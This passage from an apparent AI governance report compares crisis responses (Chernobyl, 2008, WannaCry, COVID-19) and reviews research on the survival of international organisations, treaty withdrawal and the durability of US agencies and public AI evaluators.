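The arrangements have lasted. The notification convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The IAEA runs a centre that receives warnings around the clock, keeps a manual on how governments should send them, and tests the system in exercises, such as a 2005 simulation of a serious accident at a Romanian power plant. But the IAEA's work before Chernobyl did little for people in the path of the fallout, although it helped governments write rules afterwards.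 The guidelines on reporting accidents were a year old when the reactor exploded, and the Soviet government was free to ignore them.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Governments had better tools in 2008. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September and lending between banks froze, central banks already had the legal power and the money to lend on a huge scale. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe coordinated emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. Their study, written for the British think tank Chatham House, is the fullest attempt to apply lessons from past crises to AI.

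Some of the response was improvised. The American government had no general authority to buy banks' bad assets, so it asked Congress for a $700 billion programme in the middle of the panic. The House of Representatives voted the plan down on 29 September and passed a revised version four days later.

International agreement also came quickly. The G20 had been a forum for finance ministers since 1999, and its leaders met for the first time in November 2008. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators had also compared risks in the Financial Stability Forum since 1999. In April 2009 the G20 leaders agreed to replace it with the Financial Stability Board, which had more member countries and a stronger mandate. Creating the board took only about seven months from the failure of Lehman, largely because the leaders could expand an existing body. Stricter international rules on how much capital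 banks must hold, known as Basel III, followed in 2010.

The board cannot force a country to do anything, but each year it publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. Regulators supervise these banks more closely and make them hold extra capital. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the board and the G20 are still central to financial coordination almost 20 years later.

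Of the four crises, the financial crisis gives the most support to the case for building institutions in advance. But the Financial Stability Forum had spent nine years looking for risks to the financial system and did not prevent the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules. Central banks could act because they could create money, a power they had held long before anyone planned for this emergency, and no public AI evaluator has a comparable power.

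### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It disrupted more than a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), which had to cancel appointments and operations. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost at £92 million for the NHS and about $8 billion worldwide.

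Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre only months earlier. The centre had little time to build a reputation, but it had inherited experienced staff from other teams and from GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Private companies led the first response, and the centre coordinated with them, often through informal contacts. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this response agile and effective, and argue that the centre's technical credibility gave it authority even though it was new.

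It is hard to say how much difference the centre made. Some health trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet domain whose existence made the program halt. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw in March, but many organisations, including parts of the NHS, had not installed it. Doing this routine maintenance would have prevented much of the damage without any emergency response.

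After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to major cyber incidents and gave cyber risks a place in the government's central emergency unit. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any international institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. That is plausible, but governments also had less reason to negotiate than after Chernobyl, since a fix already existed and the immediate danger had passed within days. They also credit the attack with helping to clarify that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure. United Nations experts had already agreed on such norms in 2015, so at most the attack drew attention to them.

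### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) was much better equipped in 2020 than any international body had been in 2017. It had a permanent secretariat, offices around the world and a binding treaty, the International Health Regulations, that requires countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The regulations also let its director-general declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of experts. This was the highest alert WHO could issue at the time, and the director-general issued it on 30 January 2020, when most countries had few or no known cases.

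The alarm allowed WHO to make recommendations, but governments were free to ignore them. Their responses varied widely. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, China imposed mass testing and compulsory quarantine, and New Zealand closed its borders and for a time eliminated the virus. Countries competed for vaccines and blamed one another for the outbreak. The official death count eventually passed 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times.

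WHO's members took until May 2025 to adopt a Pandemic Agreement, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. Its provisions on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness are weak or non-binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as an example of what happens without institutional foundations to build on, noting that WHO was already weakened and could not enforce its advice. Yet by most formal measures, WHO was one of the better-established institutions in any of the four crises. If a body counts as a foundation only when the response goes well, no crisis could count against the theory that institutions built in advance make the difference. A fairer reading is that WHO could raise an alarm and share information but depended on national governments to act, and many of them acted late.

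### Did better-prepared countries do better?

COVID-19 also provides the strongest evidence against preparing in advance. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both did badly in the pandemic. According to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, excess death rates in several southern US states were similar to those in the worst-hit regions of the world. Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Iceland and Taiwan had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than expected without a pandemic.

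The two countries fit a wider pattern in the early data. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither a country's score on the index nor WHO's own evaluation of its preparedness correlated with its death rate or the time it took to detect the disease. Some studies found more deaths in countries with higher scores, and *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the index failed most of its published tests.

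Those comparisons have two serious problems. The first is that countries that are good at detecting disease also report more of their deaths, so they look worse than countries that miss them. *Estimating excess mortality* puts the number of excess deaths by the end of 2021 at 18.2 million, about three times the 5.94 million that countries had reported. The second is that COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries.

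The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also changed during the pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the two in the United Kingdom and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per person (−0.55). The virus reached some well-connected, well-prepared countries first, which may explain part of the early pattern. By mid-2021, vaccines were also affecting death rates.

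Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age. They first divided each country's reported deaths by a modelled estimate of its actual COVID-19 deaths. High-income countries had reported about 75% of theirs, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. The team then replaced the reported figures with the modelled ones, adjusted them for age, and compared countries while controlling for income per person. The relationship now ran in the direction that supporters of the index had expected:

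| Outcome | Change for each 10% increase in index score | 95% confidence interval for the decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate, first 100 days | 13.5% lower | 4.8% to 21.4% |
| Infection rate, first 300 days | 9.1% lower | 1.1% to 16.5% |
| Age-adjusted death rate, first 100 days | 15.7% lower | 5.2% to 25.0% |
| Age-adjusted death rate, first 300 days | 10.3% lower | 0% to 19.5% |

Scores in the study ranged from 16.0 to 75.9, with a world average of 45.2. Taken literally, the estimate in the last row implies that the highest-scoring country would have had about 45% fewer deaths after 300 days than an equally rich country with an average score. But the interval in that row reaches zero, so the true effect could be negligible.

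There are other reasons for caution. The main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the index, which its researchers compiled after the pandemic had begun, although Ledesma and colleagues also tested the 2019 edition. The results depend on modelled deaths, which are least certain in the countries with the poorest records. One member of Ledesma's team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that helps produce the index. And because the study compares whole countries, some other difference between them could explain both higher scores and fewer deaths.

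The index also measures more than public health agencies. One of its six categories, the "risk environment", includes government effectiveness and social and economic resilience. A 10% higher score in that category was associated with 27% more complete reporting of infections, compared with 6% for the category that covers emergency response. These figures don't measure deaths, but they suggest that part of what looks like preparedness is the result of a country being well run and fairly prosperous.

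*Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) provides similar evidence. Among selected countries with detailed death records, richer countries tended to have lower age-adjusted excess mortality, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Adjusting for age hardly changed the order of the countries, so under-reporting was probably a greater problem in the early studies than age differences, at least in comparisons among countries like these.

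Geography also matters. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher preparedness scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries (a correlation of −0.53) but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. An island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, even if its laboratories are poor. Border closure has no obvious equivalent for AI, since software crosses borders through networks that few countries would be willing to cut.

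The later studies make it more likely than not that preparedness saved lives on average. But the average is weak evidence about any particular government, and the two countries ranked highest on the index still did much worse than their scores implied. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* notes that the United States was far from the worst in the world on excess deaths. Russia, Mexico and India were among the countries with higher rates, but doing better than them is a low standard for the country that ranked first. The index measured the two governments' capacity to respond and could not predict how early their leaders would decide to use it.

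### The White House pandemic directorate

The United States had also reorganised part of its pandemic staff shortly before COVID-19. After the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy. In May 2018 the Trump administration closed it as a separate unit. Its head left the government, and some of its staff moved to a new directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

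Critics see this as a clear case of a government discarding capacity just before it needed it. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued in March 2020 that its job was to notice a dangerous outbreak early and get the rest of the government to act. She thought closing it left nobody in the White House with that responsibility and contributed to the slow American response.

Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, replied that the administration had not abolished the work. He argued that the National Security Council had grown too large, that several offices had overlapping duties, and that combining them kept the experts and put all biological threats, natural or deliberate, under one team.

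Both accounts can be partly true, because the separate office and its senior leader were gone but some of the expertise remained. Nobody can establish whether the old directorate would have changed the president's decisions in January and February 2020. Officials elsewhere in the government did raise the alarm in those weeks, so a lack of warnings was not the main problem, but a senior official with a dedicated staff might have turned warnings into orders for tests and protective equipment sooner. The index doesn't settle the question. It ranked the United States first 17 months after the closure, either because the loss was small or because a score built from so many indicators could not register the loss of one office. The episode is therefore weak evidence for either side.

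### Chatham House's four factors

Wilkinson and colleagues draw on the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 to identify four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The first is framing, or whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that justifies unusual measures. The second is legitimate authority. Power tends to concentrate in a crisis, and those in charge make decisions quickly if others accept their right to do so. The third is having pathways for turning decisions into action, such as laws, forums and emergency procedures. The fourth is aligned incentives among the main players, who will otherwise undo the reforms once the pressure eases.

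All four factors are sensible, but three cases are too few to show which of them matter, because many explanations fit equally well when there are more factors than cases. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for their variety and did not include a similar shock after which nothing changed. They also judged each factor already knowing the outcome, and success means something different in each case: new international rules in finance, domestic reform after WannaCry, and both lives saved and new rules for COVID-19. Later in the study, they explain the success of the 2008 response with a slightly different list, which replaces incentives and framing with equal harm to all the major economies and a clear understanding of the cause.

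Adding Chernobyl, which the study mentions but does not examine in detail, gives a little more to compare.

| | Chernobyl | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Danger to other countries | Shared economic collapse | Untargeted criminal attack, later blamed on North Korea | Disputed origin and mutual blame |
| Authority | IAEA could convene governments | Central banks could act at once | British centre had technical credibility | WHO could advise but not enforce |
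| International pathways | IAEA and its guidelines | G20 and Financial Stability Forum | None with jurisdiction | WHO and the International Health Regulations |
| Incentives | Strong for warnings, weak for weapons | Strong in all major economies | Weak once the attack had stopped | Countries competed for vaccines |
| International result | Two treaties in five months | New board in seven months | Little change | Agreement after five years, weak on key points |

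International pathways existed in three of the four crises, but only two of those three led quickly to strong agreements. In the third, COVID-19, governments disagreed about blame and had reasons to compete, unlike in the other two. The fourth crisis, a cyberattack, had no pathway and led to almost no international action. This fits the idea that existing institutions are necessary but not sufficient, though one cyberattack is weak evidence that they are necessary.

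The same comparison only partly supports the idea of a crisis window, the limited time after a shock when governments will accept new rules. Agreements reached within five or seven months fit the idea well. But nobody can tell in advance how long a window will last, and some important agreements come long after it should have closed.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a third nuclear treaty, is the clearest example and a better test of preparation than any comparison between different crises. When Chernobyl exploded, the IAEA already had five codes and 55 guides on the safe design and operation of nuclear power plants. These were at least as detailed as its guidelines on warnings and assistance, and the need for safer reactors was just as obvious. Yet governments did not adopt the binding convention until June 1994, eight years after the accident, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency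 and IAEA. It covers only civil power plants on land and relies on countries reviewing each other's reports every three years rather than on penalties.

Both negotiations involved the same organisation, the same accident and most of the same governments, and both had technical texts to start from. The difference was probably what the treaties required. A duty to warn requires little of a government until it has an accident, while binding safety rules affect how it runs its power industry every day. This suggests that after an AI shock, governments could quickly agree on incident warnings if a draft was ready, but that a draft alone would not be enough for them to accept limits on how their companies build models.

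## Why do some treaties and international organisations outlast the governments that leave them?

Binding agreements such as the Convention on Nuclear Safety can take years to negotiate, and one election can bring in a government that wants to leave. Some institutions survive a member's departure better than others. On 14 November 1936, Nazi Germany renounced its membership of the commissions that kept the Danube, Elbe, Oder and Rhine open to shipping. The Danube, Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, but the Rhine commission, which dates from 1815, still works today.

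The Danube and Rhine commissions met different fates, but this had little to do with how well governments had designed them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, describes the Danube commission as unusually strong. It could collect tolls from ships, borrow from private lenders and issue rules without asking its members. Borrowing had saved it when it was nearly bankrupt in 1866. But after the Second World War the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the Danube, and it refused to restore free navigation under the old commission. The Rhine stayed under the control of western governments that wanted its commission back.

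Two commissions are too few to show what usually happens, so political scientists have also compared hundreds of intergovernmental organisations. These are bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings.

### How often organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, but 11 of the 24 organisations founded before 1900 were still operating.

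When an international organisation ended, its work did not always stop. In 61 cases a new organisation took over, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and another 40 organisations merged with or joined an existing one. Members dissolved 58 outright, and 48 stopped meeting without anyone formally closing them. Governments have therefore often closed an organisation to replace it, and some replacements were improvements.

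The number of international organisations that have died depends on whether those replaced by a successor count as deaths. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, start from a count that mostly excludes them, with 140 deaths among 534 organisations (26%). They also report the political scientist Julia Gray's finding that only about half of the economic organisations in her study were functioning. The rest were either dead or "zombies", which continue to operate without making progress on their mandates.

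Researchers can disagree about whether an organisation is alive. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, Gray describes the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of north African states, as dormant from 1994 and active again from 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because its members had not met since 2007, although its secretariat was still open.

This research covers only a few of the bodies that deal with AI. The OECD is the type of organisation it covers, as the new World AI Cooperation Organization will be once its founding agreement takes effect, but summits, the G7 and the network of government testers are not. The main datasets also exclude bodies created by another organisation, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites an older study in which such bodies died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than organisations that states had founded directly.

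### What survival analysis measures

A good study of what makes organisations last has to include those that still exist as well as those that have ended. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes both. An organisation founded in 1950 and still working in 2014 counts as having lasted at least 64 years.

The statistical studies of organisations' deaths discussed here use a version called the Cox model. It estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance that an organisation that has reached a given age will die in the next year:

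h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, x is a feature such as the number of members, and β is the model's estimated coefficient for that feature. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the hazard by exp(β). In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2018 results, for example, each additional member state has a coefficient of −0.032, which means the yearly risk of death is about 3% lower. Ten more members would mean a risk about 27% lower.

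The model assumes that a feature multiplies the risk by the same amount at every age. Researchers can test this and adjust for it. It is harder to rule out that something else causes both the feature and survival.

### Shocks, size and age

International organisations die mostly during major international upheavals. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calculates that 35% died per decade around the First World War (1914–1923), 27% around the Second (1939–1949) and 18% at the end of the Cold War (1989–1998), compared with between 6% and 8% in the calmer periods after 1968.

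Young organisations are the most likely to die. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of those less than ten years old died. Older ones have had time to build expertise, and governments have adapted their offices and routines to them. Nearly all the bodies created for AI are less than four years old, so a war or a severe break between the major powers would hit them at a vulnerable age.

Technical organisations, which handle matters such as postal services or units of measurement, survived the wars much better than others. Their death rates in the two wartime periods were 11% and 16%, compared with 46% and 38% for the rest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests they lasted because abandoning a shared standard is expensive and because their work rarely affects the balance of power. An AI standards body might also be protected by the expense of abandoning its standards. But testing frontier models bears directly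 on military and economic power, so a body that does this may not have the same protection.

Organisations with more members also tend to survive, at least in quiet times. Between 1968 and 1978, surviving organisations had an average of 28 members and those that died had 8. In the 1940s the averages were much closer, at 23 and 20. A large membership may help less than these figures suggest, because the 2018 study uses the last recorded number of members. Successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them, so a small membership may be a sign that an organisation is already dying.

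### Staff and flexibility clauses

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked whether an organisation's design helps it survive. They sampled 150 organisations to represent different regions and fields, and added a few prominent ones, such as the UN, if the draw had missed them. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organisation.

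The size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death. In the full model for the years since 1945, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff had about an 89% lower risk of dying than a smaller one. Only four large organisations in the sample died, and three of those deaths followed the rearmament of Germany, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

Staff can help an organisation survive by finding compromises between members, looking for new tasks when the old ones run out, and raising money elsewhere when a member stops paying. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger contributions from other governments and stayed open.

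But causation could also run the other way, because governments give large staffs to the organisations they value and are less likely to close those. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and do not try to settle it. They also found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. When they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they classified the organisation as small. Some organisations may therefore count as small partly because they died and left few records, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large staff.

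Debre and Dijkstra expected organisations to last longer if their treaties had rules for amendment and withdrawal, which are meant to help them adapt when circumstances change. They found that neither these rules nor a loosely worded mandate made a measurable difference. About three-quarters of the organisations had such rules, which left few without them for comparison, so the result is a reason not to rely on the rules but does not show that they are useless. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of death at first and a lower one after about ten years.

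Dijkstra and Debre later studied major organisations, which they define as those with more than 50 staff, strong powers such as a court, or at least half the world's states as members. About 10% of these had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. None of the 11 organisations with all three features had died. But a large staff does not guarantee survival. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and its members closed it a few years later because they no longer saw a need for it.

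### Why the studies disagree

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that large memberships and geopolitical shocks affect whether organisations survive, while Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect of either. The results differ partly because the samples are small. A study with only 36 deaths and about a dozen possible causes can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result here leaves open whether these factors matter.

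The studies also measure shocks differently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compares whole periods of upheaval with calmer ones. Debre and Dijkstra record whether an organisation's own members were fighting each other, and several of their models begin in 1945, after both world wars. The four large organisations that ended in their study fit Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's account, since it took huge upheaval to end three of them. The most likely reading of both studies is that shocks end organisations, and that small and new ones are the most vulnerable.

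None of this shows that the organisations that survive do useful work. A secretariat that is good at defending its budget may keep a failing organisation open, and Debre and Dijkstra say that survival reveals little about effectiveness. A government may have a good case for closing an organisation that achieves little, however long it has lasted.

### What happens after a member leaves

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, tested whether departures cause organisations to die. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. They dated each departure from its announcement because other members start to react then. Their main models estimate the risk of death in the year after an announcement. The multipliers and intervals below are calculated from their published coefficients and standard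 errors.

| Who announced a withdrawal | Risk of death is multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | Almost 0 | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals in general do not cause organisations to die. The first row is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the interval includes both a large reduction in risk and a sixfold increase. Simple counts are more persuasive, since only 7% of the organisations that died had ever lost a member through withdrawal. Most deaths must therefore have had other causes.

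A founder's departure seems dangerous because founders shape an organisation's purpose, and others may doubt that purpose when one leaves. But the departure can also be a symptom of problems the organisation already has. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign its new agreement in 1982. New technology had already cut demand for tin, and producers outside the council were flooding the market, so the council would probably have failed even if the two countries had stayed.

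The result for powerful members is the most surprising and the least reliable. In the study, a state counts as powerful if its economy is in the top fifth by size or among the three largest in the organisation. The coefficient is −37, which taken literally means that losing such a member makes an organisation's death almost impossible. Probably no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit, so the model could not estimate the effect. There were only about 100 such exits, and about 0.7% of organisations die in any given year, so fewer than one death would be expected even if these exits had no effect.

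Historically, organisations have often survived the loss of a powerful member. Of 51 that lost one, 44 survived and five died. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. All 12 survived, and it later rejoined six.

The two findings also conflict for the United States, which was both a founder of many postwar organisations and their most powerful member. If it leaves one of them, the first finding predicts a fivefold risk of death and the second predicts almost none. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested founder status and power in separate models, so their results cannot show which matters more when one state has both.

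Their case studies are more helpful on why some organisations survive. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, so it cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, while Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The International Bauxite Association, which represented producers of the ore used to make aluminium, closed after losing Australia. Australia mined 30% of the world's supply and announced its departure in 1991. The association could not influence the market without Australia, and it closed later in the decade.

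Unlike the industrial organisation, which could replace the money it lost, the bauxite association could not replace Australia's mines. An AI body that mainly shares research or sets common principles would resemble the industrial organisation. One that depends on access to frontier models would be closer to the bauxite association if the United States or China left.

Many departures are temporary. The 2024 study found that 40% of states that left later rejoined, and that organisations were less likely to cease to exist after a withdrawal if the state eventually rejoined. The second finding is partly circular, because a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

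### Why governments leave and what it costs them

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 average three or four a year. The rate has not been rising, although the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies.

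Withdrawal seems to be mainly a bargaining tactic. A government is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members and it has failed to change the organisation from inside. Countries whose power is declining are also more likely to leave, because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Domestic politics plays a part, but nationalist and populist governments have not been consistently more likely to withdraw than others.

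Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and a threat can be enough to win concessions. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates countries charge each other for delivering mail. It won better terms and stayed. A departure can also benefit the members that remain. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 left a more united group of countries opposed to commercial whaling. But a departure alone rarely leads to deep reforms.

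Leaving a treaty also damages a state's relations with the remaining members. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. States ratified them 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. For each, he compared how often the other members ratified agreements with that state before and after it left, then compared that change with the change among countries outside the treaty.

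In the seven years after a country left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that country. Countries outside the treaty showed no similar change. The drop was larger after prominent exits, and it extended to agreements on unrelated subjects when the treaty concerned security or the economy. This is a modest loss, and some governments will accept it in order to leave. Whatever caused the exit may also explain part of the drop. A new government that dislikes a treaty may also dislike its other members, and would have signed fewer agreements with them anyway.

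### How exit works in law

Most treaties that create organisations say how a member can leave. The government sends a formal notice and then has to wait, usually six months to two years. During that time it remains a member and still owes its dues. The delay gives the other members time to plan or offer concessions, and it lets the departing government change its mind. In January 2021, a new US president cancelled the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization before it took effect.

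If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only when the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that withdraws must give at least 12 months' notice. Some AI commitments are easier to leave. For example, a party to the Council of Europe's convention on AI can withdraw about three months after giving notice.

Domestic law determines who can give notice of withdrawal. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether they may do so. In Britain, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could begin leaving the European Union. A South African court ruled the same year that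 the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice.

A long notice period delays a government that is determined to leave but rarely stops it. Requiring a vote in the legislature is a stronger barrier, though it may not stop a government with a secure majority.

### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows that the same exit clause can matter much more in one presidency than in another. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal until it has been a party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

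| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| President announces exit | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Return | 19 February 2021 | None as of December 2026 |

The Paris Agreement bars a country from giving notice to leave until three years after the agreement takes effect for that country, so President Trump had to wait until November 2019 in his first term. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the election that he lost. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had expired again, so the exit took just over a year and left him nearly three years of his term.

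Biden was able to rejoin the Paris Agreement quickly because he, like Barack Obama in 2016, could accept it without a Senate vote. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without Senate approval, so a treaty approved by the Senate would have been no harder for Trump to leave, but Biden might have needed the votes of 67 senators to rejoin it. Requiring legislative approval to join but not to leave can therefore make a departure last longer.

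No other country followed the United States out after its first exit. According to Schmidt, the chair of the group of least developed countries called the exit a "betrayal", and other members publicly renewed their commitments. The agreement survived, and its exit clause kept the United States a member for more than three years, but the clause could not make the government pay. Long before the exit took legal effect, the Trump administration stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. The United States had by then provided $1 billion of the $3 billion it had promised.

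### Leaving soft law

A government can abandon soft law without any formal step, but leaving a binding treaty requires at least a public act. It often requires a second step at home, because many countries pass laws to carry out their treaty obligations, and those laws stay in force until the legislature repeals them.

Because a declaration has no formal exit, a new government can let it lapse without denouncing it, and a later government can pick it up again without a ratification fight. But the other members get no warning from a notice period, and the leaver may avoid some of the diplomatic consequences that Schmidt measured. His study excluded informal agreements because outsiders cannot clearly observe when a state joins or leaves one.

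The same problem makes it hard to know how well soft-law institutions last. Debre and Dijkstra cite a study by Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal that found informal intergovernmental organisations "remarkably durable", which counts against the assumption that only treaties last. But an informal group has few fixed duties that it could fail to meet and may have no secretariat to close, so it can keep meeting for years after its most important members have stopped taking part in the work.

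## What happened to public AI evaluators when governments changed?

A government can replace the head of one of its own agencies in a day, while leaving a treaty usually requires giving notice and waiting. Public AI evaluators are especially easy to change because they are new and mostly small. The American and British evaluators have each worked under both of their country's main parties, and they have fared very differently.

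### How often US agencies end

Many US federal agencies close, although political scientists used to think that almost none did. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) followed 426 agencies founded from 1946 onwards and found that 251 of them (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman had found that only about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, but his sample missed many short-lived agencies because it left out any that began after 1923 and closed before 1973.

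Lewis used the Cox model, the same method that researchers have applied to international organisations. The multipliers in the table follow from his coefficients.

| Condition | Coefficient | Yearly risk of ending is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The president is from a different party than when the agency began | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| The president's party also controls Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 0.96 | 2.6 |
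| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |

The US center began in 2023 under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. Since January 2025, a Republican has been president and his party has controlled Congress. Together, those two conditions multiply the risk by about 3.3, and the center has no statute to reduce it.

Agencies are in the most danger when one party controlled the whole government at their founding and the other party controls it now. Lewis reports that this raises the risk by 236%, but he seems to have added the separate percentages. His model multiplies the effects, so his coefficients imply that the risk becomes nearly five times as high.

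These figures are averages for agencies whose work was mostly very different from testing AI. Lewis also left out offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so his results may not apply to a small unit inside a larger agency, such as the US center.

### When an agency counts as dead

Much of the gap between Kaufman's 15% and Lewis's 59% comes from how each defined an agency's death. Lewis treated an agency as dead if the government closed it and ended all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Kaufman counted a death only when the boundary around a group of staff had disappeared. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, think Kaufman's rule may be too strict and Lewis's may exaggerate the death rate.

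Lewis's rule counts some agencies as closed even though their work continued. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties.

Greasley and Hanretty take a third view in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*. They argue that companies and the public come to trust a particular body with a particular record, so a government destroys part of that trust even if it only renames the body or merges it with another.

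The US center has survived by Lewis's rule, because it is still part of NIST despite two name changes. It has had to start again twice by Greasley and Hanretty's reasoning, and UK AISI once. None of these definitions would cover the loss of a director or a ban on publishing. Survival studies can therefore show how often governments close agencies, but they miss most hollowing out.

### What protects an agency from politics

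Insulation is an agency's legal and budgetary protection from control by the government of the day. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) estimated how much different kinds of insulation lengthen an agency's life.

| Protection | Share of agencies that had it | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
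| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, compared with 20% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 14% | About 35%, compared with 25% |
| Limits on how many leaders can belong to one party | 5% | More than twice as high |

Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, and because Congress and the president usually both have to agree to end them. But Congress may also give the best protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters. Lewis adjusted for the type of work an agency does and the politics at its founding, but had no direct measure of its political support.

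Kuipers and colleagues studied 142 American agencies outside the main government departments and found that a stronger basis in legislation made no significant difference to whether they survived. Agencies with small budgets were at greater risk, as were young agencies after the president who created them had left office. Competition with other agencies was most dangerous between the ages of three and nine. The US center has a small budget, turned three in November 2026 and was created under a president who has since left office, though it isn't the kind of independent agency they studied.

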